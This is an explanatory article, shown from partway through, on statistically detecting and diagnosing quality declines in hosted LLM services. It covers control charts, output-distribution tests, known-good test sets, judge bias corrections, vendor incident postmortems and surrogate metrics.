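| 6 | 177 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 175 | 4.67 |
| 8 | 176 | 5.50 (alarm) |

None of these nights would have set off the Shewhart chart. A third option, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), charts an average in which recent results count for more. With a weight of 0.2, each new average is 20% of tonight's result plus 80% of the previous average.

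The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of runs before each chart raises an alarm:

| True shift from the baseline | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

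With nightly runs, the CUSUM would take about ten nights to detect a lasting drop of three cases, compared with six weeks for the Shewhart chart. The retailer could lower the alarm threshold to detect declines sooner, but would get more false alarms. Running the set every hour would cut the delay to ten hours, but false alarms would come about every 19 days instead of every 15 months.

The table's figures apply only if the retailer knows the true baseline. If it set the baseline half a standard deviation too high, perhaps by using one lucky run, an unchanged system would look like one that had declined by that amount. The CUSUM would then give a false alarm after about 38 runs instead of 465.

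Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes applying such charts to any score from a live system, such as its refusal rate or how often humans correct it. After an alarm, the operator might review outputs, switch to a fallback or suspend one feature. If the system has permanently changed, the operator needs a new baseline.

Charts of live scores work only if those scores fall when quality does. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's accuracy dropped within the first 20 turns of a conversation, before a detector could have learned what was normal. Its answers became less consistent much later, after most of the accuracy had been lost. None of the drift detectors passed the study's tests. Comparison with a known-good set avoids part of this problem because it checks the answers themselves, but the set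 would need to include long conversations to catch this kind of decline.

### Tests that compare whole output distributions

An operator can also check whether a hosted model has changed without deciding which answers are correct. It collects many outputs to the same prompts at two different times and tests whether they could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by measuring how similar the outputs are to one another:

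distance = average similarity within the old outputs + average similarity within the new outputs − 2 × average similarity between old and new

The similarity of two texts is based on the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. If the average similarity is 0.60 among old outputs, 0.58 among new ones and 0.55 between the groups, the distance between the groups is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. To see whether that could be chance, the operator pools all the outputs, splits them randomly in two and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the random splits give 0.08 or more, the model has probably changed.

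Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had compressed or altered to add a hidden watermark to the text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten outputs per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the models Meta had published.

Researchers have since developed several other methods:

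- The rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) summarises, compares one output from the service with many from a reference copy. It checks whether the service's outputs fall evenly among the reference outputs when ranked by probability. The tester therefore needs a copy of the model that it can run.
- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens. They monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found about three dozen likely changes. Only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace provided these probabilities.
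- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the output text. They look for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can make one of them win every time.

The newer methods are cheap enough to run continually. At the prices Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors used, checking one service every hour would cost $0.14 a year with their method and $146 with the test by Gao and colleagues. The cheaper method was also better at detecting small, deliberate changes, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.67. Repeating 100 algebra questions gave an AUC of 0.88 but cost $332.

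The researchers used the method based on nearly tied tokens to monitor 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider, which had redirected requests for one model to another about twice its size.

That change might have improved the answers, since distribution tests detect improvement as well as decline. A large change in wording may also have little effect on correctness. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the distance between two services' outputs explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy on programming tasks. Some pairs of services had very different outputs because both were nearly always wrong, in different ways.

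The retailer could run a cheap distribution test every hour and rerun its known-good set whenever the test detects a change. If the system still passes about 180 cases, the retailer may not need to act. It should also keep its nightly runs, because the distribution test sends prompts straight to the hosted model and so can't detect faults in the retailer's own instructions or policy database.

### When the known-good set itself goes wrong

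Approved answers can become outdated. Suppose the retailer shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, and ten of the 200 approved answers mention the old period. A system that correctly quotes the new policy could fail all ten cases and lose five percentage points, while one that still quotes the old policy would pass. The retailer can prevent this by recording which policy each case depends on and reviewing the affected cases whenever a policy changes. It should compare runs from before and after the change using only the 190 unaffected cases, and start a new baseline for the other ten. Langfuse recommends checking cases older than six months every quarter, and archiving obsolete ones instead of deleting them so that old results still make sense.

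When engineers adjust a prompt until it passes a particular case, that case is no longer a fair test of how the system handles new requests. The score may rise while live quality stays the same, so the retailer hides some cases from the engineers. If the system passes 144 of the 150 cases they can see (96%) but only 41 of the 50 they can't (82%), the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller gap might be, since 50 cases give only a rough estimate. Once engineers have used the hidden cases to fix problems, those cases belong with the visible ones, and the retailer needs new hidden cases.

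As with the judges of support calls, switching to a stricter LLM judge lowers the scores even if the system hasn't changed. When Kaplan had a second model rate some of the answers, its scores were 0.36 points lower on average, more than the 0.3 points he had chosen as the smallest difference that would matter.

The remedy is to keep the old outputs and have the new judge score them as well:

| | Old judge | New judge |
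|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs from the accepted version | 90% | 84% |
| Outputs from today's version | not scored | 85% |

When the same judge scores both versions, the score rises by one point, even though comparing 90% with 85% suggests a five-point decline. Using the same judge cancels out a constant bias but not the judge's other errors. If today's version misses some refunds and the judge can't detect that, rescoring won't reveal the problem.

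A hosted judge may also change while keeping the same name. The retailer can check for this by regularly rescoring the same stored outputs. Since the outputs are fixed, any lasting change in their scores must come from the judge or its instructions. GitHub recommends keeping a record of every version of the judge's prompt and having people check a sample of its confident verdicts, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

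A known-good set can miss a decline when its requests no longer resemble live traffic. Suppose the system handles 95% of parcel requests and 75% of refund requests correctly. If refunds make up 10% of the set, the overall score is 93%. If refunds have grown to 40% of live requests, the system handles only 87% of live requests correctly, but the score on the set is still 93%. A typical sign is that results on the set stay strong while customers' ratings get worse. The retailer can reweight the categories to match current traffic and add a random sample of recent requests to cover new topics.

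Adding only failures would distort the set. If the retailer adds 20 requests that its system recently got wrong, and the system fails them again, the score falls from 180 of 200 (90%) to 180 of 220 (82%) even though the system hasn't got worse. Langfuse's guide includes a script that collects conversations with a thumbs-down. This is a convenient way to find faults, but it overrepresents customers who complain. Whenever the retailer adds cases, it should run both the accepted version and the current one on them, so that both scores refer to the same set.

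## How well have these checks caught real declines?

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that it had got worse since its release, and a simple test seemed to prove them right. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version answered 97.6% of the questions correctly and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

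All 500 numbers in the original study were prime, so a program would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the original study contained no evidence that it had lost any ability.

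A revised version of the study used 500 primes and 500 other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what guessing would achieve, while the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. But a program that rejected every number ending in an even digit or a 5 and called everything else prime would also score about 84%. This is because the researchers drew the other numbers at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the non-primes in that range have those endings. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with such obvious factors, and the March version did as badly as the June one on their test, so GPT-4 may never have been good at recognising primes.

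The June version had stopped reasoning in writing. The prompt told it to think step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Another task involved counting numbers with a property that takes several steps to check. With the instruction to reason, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, accuracy rose from 27% to 32%, so most of the loss came from the June version not following the instruction.

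This distinction matters less to an operator who depends on one fixed prompt. On programming tasks, the June version added text around its code, and the study counted code as a failure if it didn't run exactly as written. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. But the added text would still have broken a product that ran the answers automatically, and they agreed that such changes make it hard to build reliable products on a hosted model.

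The retailer's known-good set could have the same flaw as the first prime-number test. If every refund case in it deserves a refund, a system that approves everything will pass, and a more careful version may seem to have declined. The set therefore also needs cases that should be refused. When a case starts failing, rewording the prompt can show whether the system has lost the ability or only needs different instructions. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed sensitivity to the prompt among the hard problems of evaluating language models.

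### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In August and September 2025, users correctly complained that Claude's output had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run the model, all of which were active at the same time for about a week.

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August to 4 September, when repairs began | Worse answers, for 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
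| A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| A change in how Claude picks the next token exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | 26 August to 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 | The most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

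The first fault affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. The harm was less evenly spread than that because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a series of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

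Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Before releasing changes, it normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried the changes on small groups. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

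Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. As a result, the engineers often couldn't examine the answers that people were complaining about. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change.

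Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and it promised to run them continuously on the live service, where test requests can be misrouted just as users' requests can. It also added a check for unexpected characters and began building tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping the company identify and isolate the bugs.

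### Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
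- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

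Anthropic's tests did detect that lower effort slightly reduced quality, while making waits much shorter. Anthropic considered this a good trade and announced the change to users, but many of them disagreed. A larger test set would not have prevented this mistake, because the company had misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed.

The clearing bug, by contrast, got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by staff. It appeared only when someone resumed an idle session. Anthropic was also running two unrelated experiments that made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version customers used. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

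The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from Claude's instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or a margin of error, and one bad result among many can be chance. That is less likely when two models show the same drop, and withdrawing a line of instructions took little effort.

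Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the problems because users sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. It now plans to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the instructions, and gradually release any changes that might reduce quality.

Users can report only the declines they notice. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* said that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working with the agent but may not show until "3 tasks downstream" in an automated pipeline.

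### Why faults like these escape the tests

A fault that affects a small share of traffic barely changes an average. Suppose 0.8% of the retailer's requests go to a faulty server, where the success rate is 45% instead of 90%. The overall rate falls by 0.36 percentage points, and the retailer would need more than 100,000 cases per run to detect that reliably by comparing two unpaired runs. If the faulty server receives 16% of requests, the rate falls by 7.2 points and about 350 cases per run are enough. Both figures assume that test requests take the same route as customers' requests. If the retailer runs its known-good set on a separate test server, the score won't fall.

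Adding cases to the known-good set doesn't help catch a fault that occurs only in a state none of the cases reproduce. Suppose 5% of customers leave a conversation for an hour and come back, and a bug cuts their success rate from 90% to 60%. The live completion rate falls by 1.5 points. But if every case in the known-good set runs without a break, the bug won't change the set's score, whether it has 200 cases or a million. A few cases with a simulated break would probably reveal the bug.

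Counting complaints has similar limits. Suppose the retailer normally gets 160 thumbs-downs a month, and chance moves that number by about 13 in either direction. If a fault spoils 80 of 10,000 conversations and 8% of those customers respond, it might add six thumbs-downs, which nobody would notice. But six comments about Thai characters in an English answer would be conclusive, because the usual number is zero. The retailer should therefore look for new kinds of complaint as well as changes in the total.

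### Complaints without a clear decline

Users can also perceive a decline that hasn't happened. In the blog post *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws once the novelty had worn off. Bad luck can have the same effect. If an agent fails 10% of tasks at random, a user who gives it 20 tasks a week will see two failures on average. But about 4% of such users will see five or more in a given week, so with 100,000 users, some 4,000 would have reason to think the agent had suddenly got worse.

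In the autumn of 2025, complaints about OpenAI's coding agent Codex increased, but neither the company's main product metrics nor its staff's own experience showed a problem. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a team spent a week investigating possible explanations full time and found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

It did find several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make an answer switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were also using "compaction", in which the program summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, and tests confirmed that performance dropped with each compaction. Users had also connected more outside tools to the agent. Some of them may have got worse results because they were using Codex differently, even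 if the model was the same.

OpenAI changed its feedback command to help engineers investigate complaints by tracing a reported conversation to the hardware that ran it. According to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the company later found and fixed two issues that could explain another wave of complaints, this time about GPT-5.5 in Codex.

Public tests can make weak evidence of a decline look strong. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* describes a viral post from April 2026 in which BridgeMind, which runs a hallucination benchmark, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the score had dropped by only about two points on the six tasks that both runs included. Discrediting the comparison didn't prove that users were getting the same quality as before, and Claude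 Code was in fact faulty that spring.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, made a more careful case. Using logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions, she argued that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since February and increasingly edited files before studying them. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, disputed her main conclusion. He said that one change she cited had hidden the reasoning without reducing it, but acknowledged that two other changes, including the lower default effort, had probably affected what users saw.

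InfoQ says the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic later identified. But the earliest of those causes dates from March, so they can't explain a decline that began in February. Users' logs can be good evidence of what went wrong in their work without reliably showing when or why it started.

It is not known how often such complaints are justified. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), Willison wrote that they often turn out to be unfounded, but that Anthropic had confirmed 56.5 hours of degraded quality in one model. Companies tend to investigate and write about the largest waves of complaints, so those cases can't show how often the rest are false alarms.

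### The record of independent trackers

After Anthropic's 2025 account, a group called Marginlab began running Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the success rate is statistically significant if it reaches about 13.8 percentage points in a day, 4.8 points over 350 runs, or 2.3 points over 1,400 runs.

StanAngeloff noted in the online discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status on 6 April 2026 was "Nominal". The lower default effort and the clearing bug were both live that day. A benchmark task that runs without a break would never have triggered the clearing bug, and the lower effort may have reduced the success rate by too little to cross the threshold. A tracker that tested the model without Claude Code would have been even less likely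 to detect the faults, because they didn't affect Anthropic's service for developers.

*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports on LiveNerf, which began testing Claude Opus 5.5 within days of its release. The developer first asked the model 2,336 questions four times each. The model answered about 97% of them either always correctly or always incorrectly, so he kept 78 that it sometimes answered correctly. Accuracy on these was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, with no significant change.

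LiveNerf can reliably detect a change of about 6.6 points between ten-day periods on its 78 unstable questions. If a fault affected only those questions, LiveNerf could therefore detect it when accuracy on all 2,336 had fallen by only about 0.2 points. But like any test set that leaves out easy questions, it could miss a fault that mainly affected them.

The developer also tested whether LiveNerf would notice changes that he made himself:

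| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in length of output |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort cut from high to medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Reasoning effort cut from high to low | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Opus 5.5 replaced by Opus 5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | −23% |

These changes showed more clearly in length than in accuracy. Over the 30 days, the median output stayed between 588 and 606 tokens, which makes a hidden cut in effort of this size unlikely, at least on questions like these. GPT-4's answers shrank in 2023, which would have given a similar warning. Length is easy to monitor, but a shorter answer may be just as good, so a change in length is a reason to check quality rather than evidence that it fell.

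Selecting unstable questions also brought in flawed ones, because a model may answer inconsistently when a question is badly written as well as when it is hard. When the developer reviewed 80 of the selected questions, eight seemed to have wrong answer keys and about 30 were ambiguous. He kept the flawed questions so that the test would stay the same from day to day.

Hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues flagged more changes, 37 in all, though not necessarily declines. Of these, 34 involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable, and none was on the 19 OpenAI services they followed. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

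Even hourly monitoring can miss a fault in a small share of traffic. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a tracker that sends one request an hour will reach that server about once every five days. Testing more often costs more, and independent projects have small budgets. One project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Finding the cause of a falling number

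A completion rate can fall even if a system handles every kind of request as well as before. Suppose the retailer's system completes 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, and hard requests become more common:

| | Share easy | Share hard | Overall completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% |
| After | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% |

Statisticians call this a change in case mix. The retailer is serving its customers less well overall and may need more staff, but reverting to an earlier version of the system would not help.

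The case mix can also change at the same time as a real decline. If completion falls to 86% for easy requests and 46% for hard ones while the mix shifts as in the table, the overall rate is 66%, 16 points lower than before. To separate the two effects, the retailer can apply the new success rates to the old mix, which gives 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 46% = 78%. The system's decline accounts for four of the 16 points, and the change in mix accounts for the other 12.

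A shift toward easy requests can hide a decline. If the retailer starts with equal numbers of easy and hard requests and a 70% completion rate, and easy ones then grow to 80% of the total, the weaker system would complete 78% of requests. The dashboard would show an eight-point improvement even though the system had got worse at both kinds of request.

This method works only if the retailer classifies requests by something it knows before the outcome, such as the topic or the amount in dispute. If staff label a request "hard" because the system failed on it, a real decline will look like a change in the mix of requests. The categories can also be too broad. For example, if refund requests include more disputed charges than before, the completion rate for refunds will fall even though the system hasn't changed.

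Different comparisons can isolate other causes:

| What changed | Example | How the retailer could check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The host replaces or compresses it | Send stored prompts straight to the model and compare the results with earlier ones |
| The surrounding software | A new instruction or a broken policy lookup | Run the same cases through the current product and the previous version |
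| The users | More refund disputes or longer conversations | Compare completion rates within each kind of request |
| The judge | A new model scores more strictly | Have it score stored outputs again |
| The world | The courier supplies wrong tracking data | See whether human staff are also getting worse results |

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses the term "model drift" for unannounced updates by a model's host, changes in what users ask, and the effects of very long inputs. All three can look the same to an operator, and software error counts don't detect them because the system still returns an answer. But they need different remedies. The retailer might switch to another model after a bad update, assign more staff if requests have become harder, and start a fresh session when conversations grow too long.

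A decline may also have several causes at once, as in both of Anthropic's cases. If the retailer repairs its policy lookup and completion rises from 66% to 68%, the lookup was probably part of the problem. The retailer should then repeat the comparisons, because the rest of the drop may have a different cause.

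## How can the measures be combined and corrected?

An operator can check an easily collected measure, such as user satisfaction, against a smaller set of interactions whose true quality is known. The best source is a random audit, in which experts review interactions picked by chance, whether or not the customer left a rating or asked for a human.

### How many interactions to audit

The number of reviews depends on the failure rate p and the margin of error d that the operator will accept:

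reviews = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

With a failure rate of 30%, the retailer needs about 320 reviews for a margin of error of five percentage points and about 900 for three. At seven minutes per review, that takes 38 or 105 hours. Traffic volume hardly affects the number of reviews needed, so a company with a million interactions a month would need about as many as one with 10,000.

Reviewers need the order records and the policy, and they should reach their own verdict before seeing the customer's rating or an LLM judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether AI systems recommend items that exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict and so nudged people towards agreeing with it.

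A simple random sample is a poor way to find rare, costly failures. Suppose that 500 of the retailer's 10,000 conversations involve refunds of more than $200, and that in 30 of those the system sends the wrong amount. An audit of 400 random conversations would have about a 30% chance of missing all 30. The retailer can instead audit 200 of the large refunds and 200 of the other conversations:

| | In the month | Audited | Failed | Estimated failures in the month |
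|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds over $200 | 500 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| All others | 9,500 | 200 | 60 | 2,850 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 140 | 3,050 (30.5%) |

Each audited large refund stands for 2.5 conversations and each of the others for 47.5. Without these weights, the failure rate would appear to be 35% (140 of 400). If 12 of the 80 failed large refunds sent the wrong amount, the retailer can estimate that this happened about 30 times in the month, give or take 13. In exchange, the overall failure rate is less precise, with a margin of error of six points instead of four and a half. The retailer also has to sample some conversations from every group, because weighting cannot correct for conversations that had no chance of selection.

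### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Audits also show how often a cheap measure is wrong, which makes it possible to correct its average. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the measure passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

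true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 85% of the month's conversations. The true success rate is then (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82%.

If 8,182 of the 10,000 conversations are good, the judge passes 7,773 of them and 727 of the 1,818 bad ones, for a total of 8,500. The judge is wrong about 1,136 conversations, but the correction is only three points because most of its errors cancel out. A small correction therefore doesn't mean that the individual verdicts are reliable.

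The same judge understates changes. If the true success rate fell by ten points, the judge's score would fall by only 5.5. The factor of 0.55 is the formula's denominator, and statisticians call it Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies the sampling error.

The next table shows how much. In each row the true success rate is 82%, the judge has scored all 10,000 conversations, and experts have audited a random 200, of which 164 were good and 36 bad. The last column uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the audit result and adjusts it with the judge's scores.

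| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Margin of error, Rogan-Gladen | Margin of error, prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.85 | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.55 | 7.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 29 points | 5.3 points |

The audit alone has a margin of 5.3 points, so with the middle judge, the retailer would do better to ignore the judge than to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, where using the human labels for direct evaluation would have given a more precise answer. On an easier benchmark, a calibrated judge beat human evaluation alone.

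With the Rogan-Gladen correction, an operator can reuse an old audit as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The corrected estimate is still right on average even if failures become more common. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate when the failure rate changes this way, so it needs a fresh audit.

With few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero, which only hides the problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch, the judge flagged none of the 23 defects that reviewers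 had confirmed, and the correction could not recover any of them.

### When the error rates change between versions

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between versions. Suppose the retailer's new version is as accurate as the old one, at 82%, but writes more persuasively when it is wrong, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The judge now passes 88.6% of conversations. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 88.4%. The raw scores show a false improvement of 3.6 points, and the correction increases it to 6.6.

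*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this with two models that answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

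Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning, but a shared correction can mislead even when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their values of J did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. The retailer should therefore audit a sample from each version before comparing them, even though this doubles the work.

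### Outcomes that arrive later

Some failures become visible only after the interaction, when the customer calls again or a programmer removes the agent's code. Operators can count these events with little effort, but each kind appears after a different delay and misses different failures. The waiting times below are plausible choices rather than standards.

| Later event | Possible wait | Failures it misses | Events it wrongly counts |
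|---|---|---|---|
| The customer gets in touch again about the same problem | 3 to 7 days | Customers who gave up, or who phoned when the retailer tracks only chats | New questions about the same order |
| Somebody reopens the case | 1 to 2 weeks | Problems that staff log as new cases | Cases that staff closed while waiting for a courier |
| A programmer reverts the code | 2 to 4 weeks | Bugs that nobody has noticed, or that a later change repaired | Sound code that the team dropped after a change of plan |
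| The customer sends the item back for a refund | The returns period plus delivery | Customers who keep shoes that don't fit | Customers who changed their minds |

A longer wait catches more failures but delays the decision. It also includes more events unrelated to the AI system, such as a second fault in the same program.

Comparisons of repeat-contact rates are misleading when one group of customers has had less time to make contact again. Suppose 8% of a retailer's customers do so within a week, half of them in the first two days. A version of its AI system released two days ago will have a repeat-contact rate of 4%, compared with 8% for its predecessor, even if the two are equally good. The retailer has to count repeat contacts over the same number of days for both versions.

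### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

Medical researchers also have to choose between early measures and late outcomes. A trial may measure blood pressure as a stand-in for strokes, which can take years to occur. Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint. According to Weir and Taylor (2022) in *Informed decision‐making*, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a good surrogate should show clearly whether treatments differ in their effect on the outcome that matters.

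His central requirement is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. Among patients with the same surrogate result, those who received the treatment should do no better or worse than those who didn't. For the retailer, the surrogate might be a customer's confirmation at the end of a chat, and the true outcome whether the problem turns out to be solved:

| Version | Customers who confirm | Solved among those who confirm | Solved among the rest | Solved overall |
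|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| New, requirement met | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| New, requirement broken | 80% | 80% | 50% | 74% |

In the bottom row, confirmations rise by ten points while solved problems fall by four. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It would happen if the new version convinced more customers that a refund was coming without sending it.

The link between the early measure and the later outcome must also be the same in the new data as in the old, a condition that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) calls comparability. If the retailer changes the question it uses to ask for confirmation, what it learned from earlier confirmations may no longer apply.

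*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement, that a surrogate capture a treatment's entire effect, a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* considers his criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Weir and Taylor describe a more practical approach, which pools many trials and measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome. A correlation among individual patients isn't enough. Similarly, the link between satisfaction and accuracy can differ between single conversations and whole systems.

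### Learning from past experiments

Companies that run many A/B tests can use the same approach. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) presents a method for combining several early measures into one, with weights learned from past tests. The retailer could compare the change in completion in each of its last 20 tests with the later change in repeat contacts.

It would have to allow for chance, though. If one group in a test happened to have easier requests, completion would look better and repeat contacts lower, so the two would seem linked even if changes to the system never affected both. One remedy is to split each test's customers in two, then measure the change in completion in one half and the change in repeat contacts in the other.

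*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines how well this kind of prediction worked in 200 tests at Netflix. Conclusions from 14 days of data matched those from 63 days about 95% of the time. But of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results, it would have launched only 65% to 79% based on the 14-day data. High agreement is easy if most tests show no clear effect. If only ten in 100 tests had a benefit, a rule of never launching anything would be right 90% of the time.

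Sometimes the true outcome is available at the end of a test, but is too noisy to settle the matter alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average for these cases:

decision score = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the true outcome

The best weight a depends on how closely the two effects have matched in past tests and how large the new test is. A Netflix programme of 15 tests used clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome. At the median size of about five million users per group, clicks got 52% of the weight and plays got 48%. In the largest tests, with 25 million, plays got about 90%.

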